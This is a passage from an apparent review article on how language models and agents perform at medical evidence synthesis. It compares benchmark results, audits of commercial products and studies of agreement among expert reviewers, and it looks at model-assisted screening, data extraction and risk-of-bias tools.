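The clean-room scores in the table partly measure whether an agent stopped searching in time to submit an answer. Each agent could exchange at most 40 messages with its tools, and in 43 of 160 attempts it reached that limit without submitting an answer, usually because it was still searching. In these attempts the agents rarely repeated a search, but they made a median of 22 searches and opened abstracts only three times.

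The author then gave three of the agents 80 messages on 24 questions where at least one agent had run out of messages. Muse Glimmer's average rose from 0.275 to 0.569 and Ornith's from 0.113 to 0.400. Qwen3.8's rose only from 0.379 to 0.451, which could be chance. With 80 messages, Muse Glimmer matched Nemotron, which had led the clean-room ranking and had scored 0.562 on the same questions with 40 messages.

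The ranking depends on the budget, but the gap between the two conditions remains. With 80 messages, the three agents still scored 0.32 to 0.41 points lower on those questions than they did in the open condition. Some of this gap may be impossible to close, because an agent that reads only abstracts may not have the numbers it needs to calculate the reviewers' pooled estimate. Submitted clean-room answers almost always lacked this estimate.

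### Too confident or too cautious?

Jung and colleagues found mostly overstatement, whereas *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that failed clean-room answers mostly understated the evidence. Of 17 failed answers that an AI assistant classified, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review and 2 overstated the finding. Several differences between the two tests could explain this apparent disagreement.

The 17 answers are all failures, but the assistant also classified 11 clean-room answers that passed. Of those, 7 overstated the evidence and 1 understated it. Over all 28 answers, understatement (11) and overstatement (9) were about equally common. The scoring may explain why understatement was more common among the failures and overstatement among the passes. An agent that finds little evidence will tend to rate the certainty low and also lose the marks for the estimate, so it fails. Leaving out the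 hedge loses only a mark or two, so an agent that does this but gets the direction right still passes.

The two tests also agree where their conditions are most alike, since agents in both overstated findings after reading the Cochrane review. Agents understated findings only when the review was hidden and they had little more than abstracts. In every such case, the assistant also recorded that the agent had faithfully reported what it could find. Caution is the right response to thin evidence, even if reviewers with the full reports could justify more confidence. The agents that Jung and colleagues tested could also read web pages and open-access papers, which may have given them more reason, or more material, to be confident.

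The mix of questions also affects whether a system appears overconfident or underconfident. A system cannot understate the certainty of evidence that reviewers rated very low, or overstate the certainty of evidence that they rated high. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, reviewers rated the evidence high or moderate certainty for 35 of the 65 questions, low for 20 and very low for 9. An agent that always answered "low certainty" would understate 35 of these ratings and overstate 9. With a different set of reviews, the same agent could appear overconfident.

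The two tests also used different models and counted errors differently. Jung and colleagues tested commercial systems, while the agents in *EvidenceAgentBench* were small enough to run on a laptop. Jung and colleagues count an overstated fact as a contradiction, so it enters their most prominent statistic, while an understated one may be counted among the many unsupported facts. A fair comparison would run the same agents on the same questions and classify every certainty error by direction. Until then, the finding that models overstate certainty after reading a review has better support, because it appeared in different models under two different methods.

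### Finding the studies but leaving them out

The clean-room tests score only the final answer, so they cannot show where an agent lost the evidence. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tracked the studies through each stage. They collected 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, recorded which articles the reviewers had included, and placed those articles in a collection of 140,585 PubMed records. The systems received the research question and its PICO elements, searched the collection and wrote a report that had to list the included articles. The researchers tested them on 86 of the meta-analyses, each with about 20 included articles in the collection.

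The first 200 results from the best search program contained 91.7% of the articles that the reviewers had included. About 17 of those 200 results belonged in the review, and most of the other 183 were on the right topic but had the wrong population, comparison or study design. Three models, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each read the 200 titles and abstracts and wrote a report. Their reports listed only 48.4% to 51.2% of the articles that the reviewers had included.

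To test whether the irrelevant articles were the cause, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct ones. The share it listed was still 48.0%. Eight of the 86 reports listed no articles, and the other 78 listed only correct ones but left many out.

Xie and colleagues think the main difficulty is applying the reviewers' eligibility rules consistently. The experiment with only correct articles also suggests a simpler cause. GPT-5.4 may have cited only some of the studies, as many summaries do. If so, the missing articles may still have influenced its conclusion, but a reader could not tell whether they had, and a systematic review has to account for every study.

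Another system does show errors of judgement. It screened each article explicitly before writing, and accepted only 49.0% of the articles that its search had found and the reviewers had included. It judged them from titles and abstracts alone, which sometimes omit the detail that makes a study eligible.

Finding more studies did not lead to better conclusions either. Xie and colleagues labelled each published conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the systems matched the label in 51.2% to 61.6% of cases. With 86 questions, the margin of error is about ten points, so the systems were hardly distinguishable. Systems using the best search program did not match the labels more often than those using the simplest one, which matched words. The reports also covered only 27% to 36% of the reviewers' key findings.

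The test has some leakage of its own, because the researchers removed the meta-analysis that supplied the answer but left other reviews in the collection. Of the 1,135 articles that ranked among the first 20 results but were not part of the review, 167 were other syntheses, some of which may have answered the same question. Even so, most systems got the direction right only a little more than half the time.

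### Screening is easier than extracting

In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on the stages of one large review. The review is about automating literature reviews, not a clinical question, but it follows the same stages as a clinical review. Reviewers screen titles and abstracts, read the full texts, and then extract information from the papers they include.

Combining the votes of several models worked well for the first stage. The combined vote kept every relevant paper in the evaluation sample and spared the researchers from checking about 90% of 40,981 further records. The researchers still had to reject more than half of the 4,165 papers that the models kept. They also checked a sample of 500 papers that the models had excluded and found only two that belonged in the review.

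For full texts, the best model also kept every relevant paper, and 91% of the papers it accepted belonged in the review. This result is less impressive because 172 of the 200 papers the researchers had labelled were relevant. Accepting every paper would also have kept all the relevant ones, and 86% of the accepted papers would have belonged in the review.

Extraction was much harder. The models gave the correct publication year for at most 97% of papers. When they sorted papers by computational approach, the overlap between their categories and the researchers' was only 37%. For free-text information, no model recovered more than about 30% of the evaluation results or 25% of the limitations that the researchers had recorded. Some models were accurate in what they extracted, with a precision of up to 92% for results, but these models recovered little.

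Errors also add up from one stage to the next. In one run on 1,000 papers, Llama 3.3 70B kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the first stage. After further screening, 33 papers reached extraction, and the model got every field right for only four of them. Requiring every field to be right is a strict standard, since one field can have several defensible answers. The researchers also checked the consistency of their own screening decisions, but not whether a second team would have extracted the same information.

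The weak result for limitations matters because they affect how certain a conclusion is. A reviewer who rates evidence with GRADE needs to know how many participants dropped out and who knew which treatment each participant received. A model that misses three quarters of the limitations will produce a summary that looks accurate, but it will lack information it needs to lower its certainty rating. Clinical trial reports follow stricter conventions than papers about software, so models may extract information from trials more accurately than in these tests, particularly numbers such as the sample size.

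### An audit of products that people use

Jung and colleagues also tested three products on the same 268 questions: Google AI Overview, the generated summary that appears above some search results; Google AI Mode, a conversational version of the search engine; and OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians whose makers report more than 200 million consultations. Outside researchers cannot filter the sources these products use, so they could find the Cochrane review.

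| Product | F1 | Answers with at least one contradicted fact | Contradicted facts, share of all facts | Reviewers' facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 50.8% | 3.0% | 51.7% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 56.3% | 5.5% | 33.6% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 59.0% | 6.2% | 35.2% |

OpenEvidence was the best of the three on every measure, although about half its answers contradicted the review, almost as many as for the Google products. Its answers averaged almost 30 facts, against about 17 for Google's, so its individual statements were about half as likely to contradict the review. It also covered much more of what the reviewers had concluded. Its F1 is close to the 0.508 that o3-deep-research reached with free search, so a specialised medical product did about as well as a general research agent.

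Jung and colleagues argue that the products' failures come from unreliable synthesis and not from missing information, because the Cochrane review was available to them. The audit does not establish this, because the researchers could not see everything the products had read and so could not always tell whether they had found the review. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, agents missed an available review in 13% to 17% of attempts, and those that missed it failed far more often. Missed reviews may also explain some of the products' errors.

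The questions were also not typical of what people ask. Jung and colleagues derived them from the objectives of Cochrane reviews, so each named the patients, the treatment and usually the comparison. They added an instruction to write one paragraph from the best evidence and to discuss its strengths, limitations and contradictions. A patient who types a few words into Google gives the system less detail and does not ask for limitations. The audit cannot show whether such a patient gets a better or worse answer, but a precise question with a request for caution ought to make a good answer more likely.

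Experts rated products of this kind more favourably in the DeepER-Med test, whose competitors included OpenEvidence and Google AI Mode. But those experts judged whether answers seemed accurate, and few of their questions were clinical, whereas the audit measured whether answers on clinical topics matched one team's review. An answer can satisfy a knowledgeable reader and still differ from the review, especially if it misstates how certain the finding is.

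## How far experts agree with one another

Each test so far has marked a model against the conclusion of a single review team, but another team might have reached a different one. TheNNT, a website that rates treatments by colour for their balance of benefit and harm, has published three verdicts on clot-dissolving drugs for stroke. The first was red (no benefit), the second was green for one of the drugs, alteplase, and the third was yellow (unclear). Contributors to SGEM, an emergency-medicine podcast, wrote the third. According to SGEM (2021), no relevant trial appeared between the first two verdicts, and both teams examined essentially the same data. If a test used any one of the three verdicts as the correct answer, the other two would count as wrong.

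### Two teams with the same data

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on expert agreement concerns rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use to fuse bones of the spine. After a controversy about its harms, the manufacturer, Medtronic, agreed to release its trial data through a project at Yale University. The project commissioned two centres known for their systematic reviews, the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University, to pursue the same research aims. Each received the individual records of 2,091 participants in 17 trials, and neither knew the other's methods or findings until both had published. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) compared the results in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*.

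| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Method for fusion | All types of operation pooled | Each type of operation analysed separately |
| Successful fusion at 24 months, risk ratio | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for operations from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) for operations from the back |
| Cancer at 24 months, risk ratio | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer at 48 months, risk ratio | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |
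| Conclusion | More fusion, but too little pain relief to matter; cancer evidence inconclusive | No proven advantage over a bone graft; possibly important harms |

The estimates are close, and most of the disagreement comes from choices that a statistician could defend either way. Oregon analysed the operations separately, so each analysis had fewer patients, and both confidence intervals for fusion include 1. This does not fully explain the disagreement, because pooling Oregon's two fusion results with the fixed-effect method gives 1.10 (0.97 to 1.25), which is still not significant. York had also obtained the records of one more trial, which no company had sponsored. Oregon had not asked for them.

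The right answer to a MedEvidence question about fusion would be "higher" if the annotators had used York's review, and "no difference" if they had used Oregon's. But both reviews conclude that patients gain little and that the cancer risk is unsettled, so a surgeon would learn much the same from reading either conclusion in full. A test that turns single findings into labels can therefore make two teams seem to disagree more than they do.

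### Teams that choose their own trials

York and Oregon started from the same trials, but most teams find their own, and the overlap can be small. In *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic* (2015), Useem, Brennan and colleagues matched 40 Cochrane meta-analyses about heart and circulatory disease with 40 by other groups. Each pair covered the same condition, treatment and outcome, and appeared within five years of each other. Only 129 of the 344 trials were in both meta-analyses of a pair.

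The results differed notably in 15 of the 40 pairs. In seven, one result was statistically significant and the other was not. In five, the effects pointed in opposite directions, and in three, one effect was at least twice as large as the other. The first two kinds of difference, found in 12 pairs (30%), could change the answer in a test like MedEvidence. This share probably overstates how often two teams would disagree about the same evidence, because in some pairs the teams worked years apart and the later one had newer trials to include.

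Reviewers also differ in how they interpret results. *Meta-analysis of clinical trials as a scientific discipline. II*, from 1987, sorted 46 papers into 20 groups, each about the same therapy. The statistical conclusions differed within 10 groups and the clinical conclusions within 14. In at least four groups, reviewers whose statistical conclusions agreed reached different clinical conclusions, so some must have gone further beyond the numbers than others. Useem and colleagues cite evidence that Cochrane reviewers tend to acknowledge more limitations than other reviewers and to endorse their results more cautiously.

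Experts agree more often on the direction of an effect than on which evidence to rely on. The Jadad algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for choosing among conflicting reviews. *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* reports 21 cases in which researchers repeated a choice that others had already made with the algorithm. They picked a different review in 13 cases, but the direction of the effect was the same in 18 of the 21.

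### Where the differences arise

Experts who work from the same data usually calculate nearly the same result. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tried to recalculate 121 published meta-analyses from the data originally used. Ten did not report enough data. In 104 of the other 111, the recalculated estimate and interval width were within 10% of the originals. No recalculation changed the direction of a result or whether it was statistically significant.

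Results vary more when a second team also decides which studies qualify and which numbers to take from them. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated these steps for ten reviews. Two experienced reviewers worked from the full reports of the included and excluded studies, without knowing the original results. They disagreed with the original teams about whether 13 of 185 articles qualified. Of the 46 study results that both teams extracted, 19 differed for reasons other than software. The original reviews often did not explain which result to use when a study reported several, and sometimes the two teams read slightly different values off a graph.

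Eight of the ten new meta-analyses differed from the original by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of the interval. Only one differed in statistical significance, and that was because the study coordinator had not passed on a rule about length of follow-up. After the team corrected its own mistakes, five still differed by more than 10%, but none differed in direction or significance. As a further check, the researchers changed how they handled data estimated from graphs or medians, and two of the ten conclusions changed.

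These figures are reassuring about pooled estimates, but with no changes in only ten reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. Hamilton and colleagues also chose well-reported reviews with at most ten studies in the analysis, which made agreement more likely. The second team reused the original question, the list of articles and, where needed, the ratings of bias. It did not rate the certainty of the evidence or write a conclusion, the two steps where models have most often differed from reviewers.

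Published reviews also contain errors. Hamilton and colleagues describe an investigation of 201 reviews of adverse events that found errors in 17% of 10,386 extracted items. These errors changed the direction or significance of fewer than 10% of the meta-analyses. They also cite a smaller study by Ford and colleagues, which found more serious problems in eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Between them, six of the reviews missed 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones. Corrections reversed the statistical significance of 4 of the 16 meta-analyses. Any benchmark that takes its answers from reviews will include a few such mistakes, and a model that answers those questions correctly will lose marks.

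### Agreement on certainty

The certainty rating determines whether a conclusion reads "reduces" or "may reduce", and studies have found different levels of agreement among experts on that rating. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, had students of research methods and members of the GRADE working group rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. When the raters relied on a general impression, the reliability for two raters was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. When they applied GRADE after two training exercises, it rose to 0.66 for the students and 0.72 for the working group.

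Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, found much weaker agreement when pairs of experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three reviews from their own centre. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.44 in the first review and 0.18 in the third. In the second, where kappa could not be calculated, the raters agreed on 58% of ratings. The reviews were broad, two included non-randomised studies, and many outcomes had no meta-analysis. Mustafa and colleagues' result probably shows what trained raters can do under good conditions, and agreement can fall this far when the evidence is messier.

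Hartling and colleagues' raters had the most consistent trouble judging precision, with a kappa of about 0.2 in all three reviews. To call a result precise, a reviewer must decide how large an effect would matter to patients, and many fields have no accepted threshold. The raters were also unsure how to apply the rules when a result showed no difference. Without a threshold, reviewers cannot reliably tell "no difference" from "uncertain effect". The best models in MedEvidence often confused these two answers, so some of their errors involve judgements on which experts also disagree.

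### One set of model ratings, two yardsticks

A model's score depends on the experts who mark it, as Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate trials using RoB 2, Cochrane's revised tool for rating bias, which has five domains and an overall rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Three trained reviewers who were new to these trials also rated them and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers compared the model's ratings with this panel's and with those in the published Cochrane reviews.

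For 20 trials, experts rated how much bias affected the estimated effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not the patients followed it. The table shows how far the experts agreed on the overall rating.

| | Match with Cochrane | Match with the new panel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.5% | 65% |
| Always "some concerns" (calculated) | 60% | 75% |
| New panel | 85% | – |

The model rated each trial twice, so 57.5% is 23 of 40 ratings and 65% is 26. A difference of three ratings could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in the domain that covers whether investigators reported results selectively, where the model agreed with the panel 93.8% of the time and with Cochrane 73.8%.

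Huang and colleagues explain why the two groups of experts differed. Some Cochrane reviewers gave investigators the benefit of the doubt. One trial report did not describe how the investigators had concealed the allocation, but the reviewers assumed that an experienced team had done it properly and left out the details to save words. The groups also followed different rules for trials in which patients who knew their treatment reported their own symptoms. The new panel, like the model, read only the main text of each article, not the protocols and supplementary files where a reviewer would look for signs of selective reporting.

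The panel was not a neutral standard either, because the researchers had refined the prompt on six other trials until the model's answers were close enough to the panel's. A model given the same instructions and text as one group of experts should agree more with that group, so its higher score against the panel need not mean that Cochrane's ratings were wrong. The 7.5-point difference shows that percentage agreement depends on how well a model fits a particular team's rules, as well as on the quality of its judgement.

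Even so, the choice of reference ratings explains only a small part of the model's shortfall. The two groups of experts gave the same rating to 17 of 20 trials, and a program that always answered "some concerns" would have matched each group more often than the model did. With 20 trials, the true rate of agreement between the experts could be between about 64% and 95%, so the size of the model's shortfall is uncertain.

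The model also made errors that disagreement among experts cannot explain. For another 20 trials, where the question concerned patients who followed their treatment, Cochrane and the new panel rated every trial at high risk overall, but the model gave that rating only 70% of the time. The figure rose to 90% when the researchers applied the tool's decision rules to the model's answers to the tool's detailed questions. Much of the error therefore came from how the model combined its answers into a rating.

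This comparison makes the experts look slightly more consistent than they were, because the panel reached a consensus before the researchers compared its ratings with Cochrane's. When the three members rated the first 20 trials separately, their agreement on the overall rating had a kappa of 0.57. Könsgen, Barcot and colleagues also found, in *Inter-review agreement of risk-of-bias judgments varied in Cochrane reviews*, that different Cochrane teams sometimes rated the same trial differently.

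### What reviewers can find out, and what changes later

Some disagreement between models and expert reviewers arises because the reviewers had evidence that the model didn't. Hamilton and colleagues took the data for 14 of 52 study reports from graphs, which a model that reads only abstracts does not see. When a report lacked the numbers they needed, they tried to contact the investigators. The cholera reviewers searched two trial registers, which can include unpublished trials. For rhBMP-2, the York and Oregon teams had protocols, the company's internal reports and brief histories of patients who came to harm.

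Most reviewers have less than that, and their letters requesting more information often fail to get it. When Nguyen and colleagues asked review authors for their data or computer code, only 22 of 118 provided any. An unanswered letter can still affect a conclusion, because a reviewer who cannot find out how many patients dropped out may rate the evidence as less certain. A model with only the abstract may not detect that anything is missing.

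A conclusion can also change when new trials appear. Cochrane aims to re-examine the literature every two years, and Jung and colleagues cite a finding by French and colleagues that most conclusions stay stable over time. An older review can therefore usually serve as the reference answer when testing a model, though an outdated one misled an agent in *EvidenceAgentBench*.

When a review's conclusions stay the same after an update, this is weaker evidence that experts agree than it seems, because the reviewers start from the previous version's question, criteria and often its judgements. An independent team would make those choices itself, as the York and Oregon teams did.

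### The missing human score

Nobody appears to have measured how well a second review team would do on SciConBench, MedEvidence, MedMeta or EvidenceAgentBench. The score of 0.95 on SciConBench comes from grading the conclusions of 100 reviews against the reviews themselves. Jung and colleagues call it an upper bound, not a human baseline, and note that most clinicians who use Cochrane reviews have never produced one.

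The closest human comparison comes from MedEvidence, where three clinicians scored 72% on 20 questions. They saw the same texts as the models, as a fair comparison requires, but they worked quickly and were not a review team. In MedMeta, people graded the models' conclusions but did not write their own.

*The REPRISE project*, the protocol for the research programme behind Hamilton and colleagues' work, proposed that 15 teams each synthesise the same studies for two reviews, with little information about the original methods. This would have shown directly how much the experts' conclusions varied. Hamilton and colleagues describe their study as the last of the programme, but they do not report this comparison.

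A fair human score would come from experienced reviewers who had not seen the original review. They would answer the same question as the model, from the same texts and at the same length, and the same judge would score their answer. With two such teams, researchers could also compare the experts with each other. If the teams read full reports while the model read only abstracts, the difference in scores would reflect both the extra information and the difference in skill.

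Researchers could roughly estimate expert agreement with less work by taking pairs of published independent reviews, like those that Useem and colleagues matched, and scoring one conclusion against the other with SciConBench's method. The result would understate expert agreement, since the two teams often included different trials and emphasised different outcomes. But a system in the clean room also chooses its own trials and outcomes, so this score would be a more suitable comparison for the system's 0.3 or 0.4 than 0.95 is.

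### How much the experts' variation can excuse

Disagreement among experts could account for a good part of the gap between models and expert reviews on some tests. In MedEvidence, the best model differed from the reviewers on about 38% of questions, and clinicians differed from them on 28%, nearly three quarters as often. For the overall bias ratings in Huang and colleagues' first 20 trials, the model differed from Cochrane 42.5% of the time and the new panel did so 15% of the time, about a third as often. Both comparisons rest on 20 cases, and people and models may have erred on different ones, so these fractions are rough. Even so, comparing a model with a perfect score overstates how far it falls short of another expert, by an amount that depends on the task.

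The usual reply is that differences in expert judgement should go both ways, with a second team sometimes more confident than the first and sometimes less. Models have often erred in one direction, which such differences would not explain. GPT-3 favoured treatments more often than Cochrane reviewers did, and the models in MedEvidence seldom answered that an effect was uncertain.

The reply is less decisive than it looks, because other expert reviews are not spread evenly around Cochrane's. Useem and colleagues found that the non-Cochrane reviews reported larger effects on average, with less precision. Cochrane's reviewers are at the cautious end of the profession, so another competent team would probably also look optimistic beside them. A model trained on the medical literature as a whole may have picked up that literature's usual degree of confidence. Models also do not always lean the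 same way, as understatement and overstatement were about equally common in the clean-room setting of *EvidenceAgentBench*.

But a difference in caution cannot explain why agents that had read a Cochrane review worded its finding too strongly in 18% of their answers. They were working from the reviewers' verdict rather than weighing the trials themselves, and in most of the answers that were worded too strongly, they gave a certainty level close to the reviewers' own. An agent that reports low certainty and then writes "reduces" is overstating the finding by its own rating as well as by Cochrane's.

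Review teams may reasonably disagree about whether to pool trials of different operations, but some errors are not matters of judgement. No team should conclude that a treatment fails because three small trials each missed statistical significance, count two reports of one trial as independent support, or let the order in which it reads the trials affect its conclusions. Because researchers can identify these errors without deciding which experts are right, the errors are the firmest evidence that models still fall short.

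As a separate test of the optimism itself, researchers could score the same model answers against both the Cochrane and the non-Cochrane review of a question, as Huang and colleagues did with two sets of bias ratings. If the answers matched the non-Cochrane reviews better, part of what researchers now count as overstatement would reflect the usual confidence of the medical literature. Patients would still get a more hopeful account of the treatment than the most careful reviewers would give.

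## Language models in the making of reviews: trials, case studies and guidance

Most of the tests described so far have a model write the last paragraph of a review, but reviewers spend most of their time on the earlier steps. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a system for automating the whole process, puts the usual effort at about 1,100 hours over 67 weeks. Models do some of the earlier steps about as well as people, so they can still help reviewers even if they score poorly on conclusions.

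### Searching and screening

Reviewers have least reason to rely on a model for searching. A guide on the University of British Columbia's wiki quotes a 2025 assessment by Clark and colleagues that generative AI may assist people with most tasks "other than searching". The guide advises reviewers to consult a librarian and to use AI search tools only to find a few relevant papers to start from. *LUMEN* (2026), a test of an automated review system in five fields, describes two difficulties that a better search program would not remove. In one field, the system lost 9 of 15 relevant studies because there were no PDFs of articles from before 2000. The system also could not refine the clinical question, because trial names are ambiguous, treatments overlap and investigators define outcomes differently.

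Models are much better suited to screening. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash screened titles and abstracts for five reviews. They kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies and reduced the amount people had to read by 62% to 97%. A third model, Qwen 2.5, reduced the reading further but kept only 77% to 89% of the eligible studies. Even 90% can be too low, because a review with 20 eligible studies would lose two of them.

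### Extracting the data

Reviewers extract data by copying each study's design, participants and results into a table. Usually two people do this separately and compare their tables. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared this with a method in which Claude extracted the data and a reviewer checked them. They ran both methods side by side in six ongoing reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 items. The people judging the results did not know which method had produced each value.

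| | Model extracts, person checks | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of the available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 14 hours in a review of 20 studies. The time saving is less certain than the accuracy because the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently.

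The two methods gave different values for 22.8% of the items, but their error rates of 9% and 11% add up to only 20%, so for some items both values must have been acceptable. This is another sign of how much careful reviewers vary.

Models that work alone do worse, especially on the numbers that a meta-analysis needs. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on the reports of 36 sepsis studies. The models extracted 82% to 92% of the background details without error, but only 28% to 81% of the outcome data. When the researchers repeated the task weeks later, the models gave the same outcome data as before only 45% to 66% of the time.

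*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a newer case study in health economics, also had mixed results. The tool's average accuracy was 73%, and it got at least one item wrong in every study. A quarter of the cost figures were wrong.

Omissions were the most common error in the studies by Gartlehner and colleagues and by Oami and colleagues. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) also found that models were usually right about what they extracted but left out key information. Prompts written for each review raised the share of data found by up to 15%. The paper recommends choosing among three levels of automation according to how complex the data are and how much an error would matter.

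Such errors would change the result of the two invented stroke trials, which showed a significant benefit only when pooled. If a model omits one trial, the benefit is no longer significant. If it swaps the treated and untreated groups in one trial, that trial's risk ratio changes from 0.75 to 1.33 and the pooled ratio becomes 1.00 (0.80 to 1.24).

A meta-analysis of ten trials needs 40 such numbers, because each trial contributes the cases and participants in two groups. If each number had a 2.5% chance of a major error, 64% of such meta-analyses would contain at least one. At the 2.7% rate for people working without a model, 67% would. Errors probably cluster in badly reported trials, so the true figures may be lower, but neither method is safe without a further check of the numbers in the pooled analysis.

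### Judging the risk of bias

Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini the full text of 29 trials and a prompt containing the decision rules of Cochrane's RoB 2 tool. The model rated the five domains of each trial twice. With "some concerns" and "high risk" counted as one category, its ratings matched the Cochrane reviewers' on 73.1% of the domains the first time and 75.9% the second.

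The reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains as low risk, so a program that always answered "low risk" would have matched them 78.6% of the time. On its first attempt, the model found only 61% of the problems the reviewers had identified, and on its second it found 53%. In 55 of the 74 mismatches, it had picked out the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently, so better extraction would not have helped.

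A person can correct some of these judgements. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained a small open model on 4,321 ratings from published reviews that used the older version of Cochrane's tool. A clinician selects a passage from the trial report, and the model suggests a rating with a supporting quotation and a short explanation. Two clinicians separately used the system on 161 ratings from 24 trials.

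The model's suggestions matched the reference for about 74% of the ratings. After checking them, one clinician matched the reference for 82.0% of the ratings and the other for 84.5%. Neither changed a correct rating to a wrong one, but one corrected only 13 of 42 errors and the other 18 of 43. The two experienced reviewers who set the reference had agreed on 149 of the 161 ratings (93%) before they discussed their differences. The reviewers could consult trial protocols, so the comparison is uneven, but the model's suggestions may also have swayed the clinicians. A group of clinicians working without the model would have shown whether they did.

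### Pooling the results

Once the numbers are in a table, pooling them is arithmetic that an ordinary statistical program does exactly and repeatably. Reviewers still have to decide what to pool and which statistical model to use. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that places several language-model agents inside a statistical workflow. The workflow calculates each study's effect size and pools the results, and the system records the agents' intermediate decisions so that a reviewer can inspect them.

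*meta-pipe* leaves more of the choices to people. It has ten stages and must wait for a human decision at five points. The paper describes the system but does not test it, and a comparison with published Cochrane reviews is under way. Few studies have measured pooling on its own, and the most informative results come from a system that reproduced whole Cochrane analyses.

### TrialMind, otto-SR and EviSearch

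TrialMind combines searching, screening and extraction under expert supervision. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (2025), its developers asked two people to pick the ten most relevant records out of 100 for each of four reviews. TrialMind had ranked the records for two of the reviews. With the ranking, the participants found 71.4% more of the relevant studies, in relative terms, and took 44.2% less time. They also extracted data from ten studies, half with TrialMind's help. With only two participants, the results could reflect their habits, and choosing ten records from 100 is easier than screening thousands.

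Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues built otto-SR, the most ambitious of the three. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers. In screening 32,357 records, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies, while the researchers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the ineligible ones. In extracting 4,495 data points, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%.

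The people in this comparison may have been a weak standard, since reviewers working without a model reached 89.0% in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. The two studies used different data and scoring, so this is only a hint. otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings also agreed almost perfectly with the reference (0.98 on RoB 2), far better than o3-mini's in Lai and colleagues' test. Part of the difference may come from the statistic, Gwet's AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses and can stay high when most trials have the same rating.

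Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, which involved 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. Two results became statistically significant and one lost its significance. Changes in 3 of 12 reviews are a strong argument for faster updating. But the 114 studies probably include both studies that the reviewers missed and studies that appeared after their search, which are very different findings. Two people also checked every discrepancy before the pooling, so the results reflect the combined work of the system and human reviewers. The experiment produced pooled estimates but no certainty ratings or written conclusions.

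Critics have mainly objected that outsiders can check very little. A librarian writing the UBC Wiki's entry *Otto-SR* could not assess the tool because its makers had not released it. The developers' first abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced on the site infoDOCKET, presented otto-SR as automating reviews "from initial search to analysis", but the revised one limits the aim to screening, extraction and risk of bias, and to testing whether the system can update existing reviews. The problem extends beyond otto-SR. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, a group that includes Cao, found that researchers reported good performance for models in systematic reviews but rarely reported safeguards that others could verify.

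Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, built a system that makes checking easier. It fills in a table of 133 columns for each trial of treatments for one kind of advanced prostate cancer:

1. One agent reads the whole article, including images of its pages. Another searches the text and reads only the pages it finds.
2. A third agent extracts the same data before it sees the others' answers, then compares all three and chooses a value.
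3. A verifier reads the cited page and answers the question itself before comparing its answer with the chosen value.
4. A person receives the values on which the first two agents disagreed or which the verifier could not reproduce.

EviSearch scored 91.7% without human review, slightly below its best single agent (92.3%). The advantage of using several agents was that their disagreements showed which values to check. The values sent for review made up 15.6% of the table and contained 40% of the errors. Correcting all of those errors would raise the score to 95.2%, but real reviewers would probably correct fewer. If they caught only a third, about the same share as the clinicians in Li and colleagues' study, the score would be about 93%.

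Every value in the table had a citation, and the verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values from the cited page, but the system lost about 8% of the marks. Some of the loss comes from omissions, which have no value to verify. Ahuja and colleagues also designed the verifier to answer first because a number on the cited page may answer a different question from the one in the table. A model judge scored the system on a single disease, so the system's accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

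### From good steps to a good conclusion

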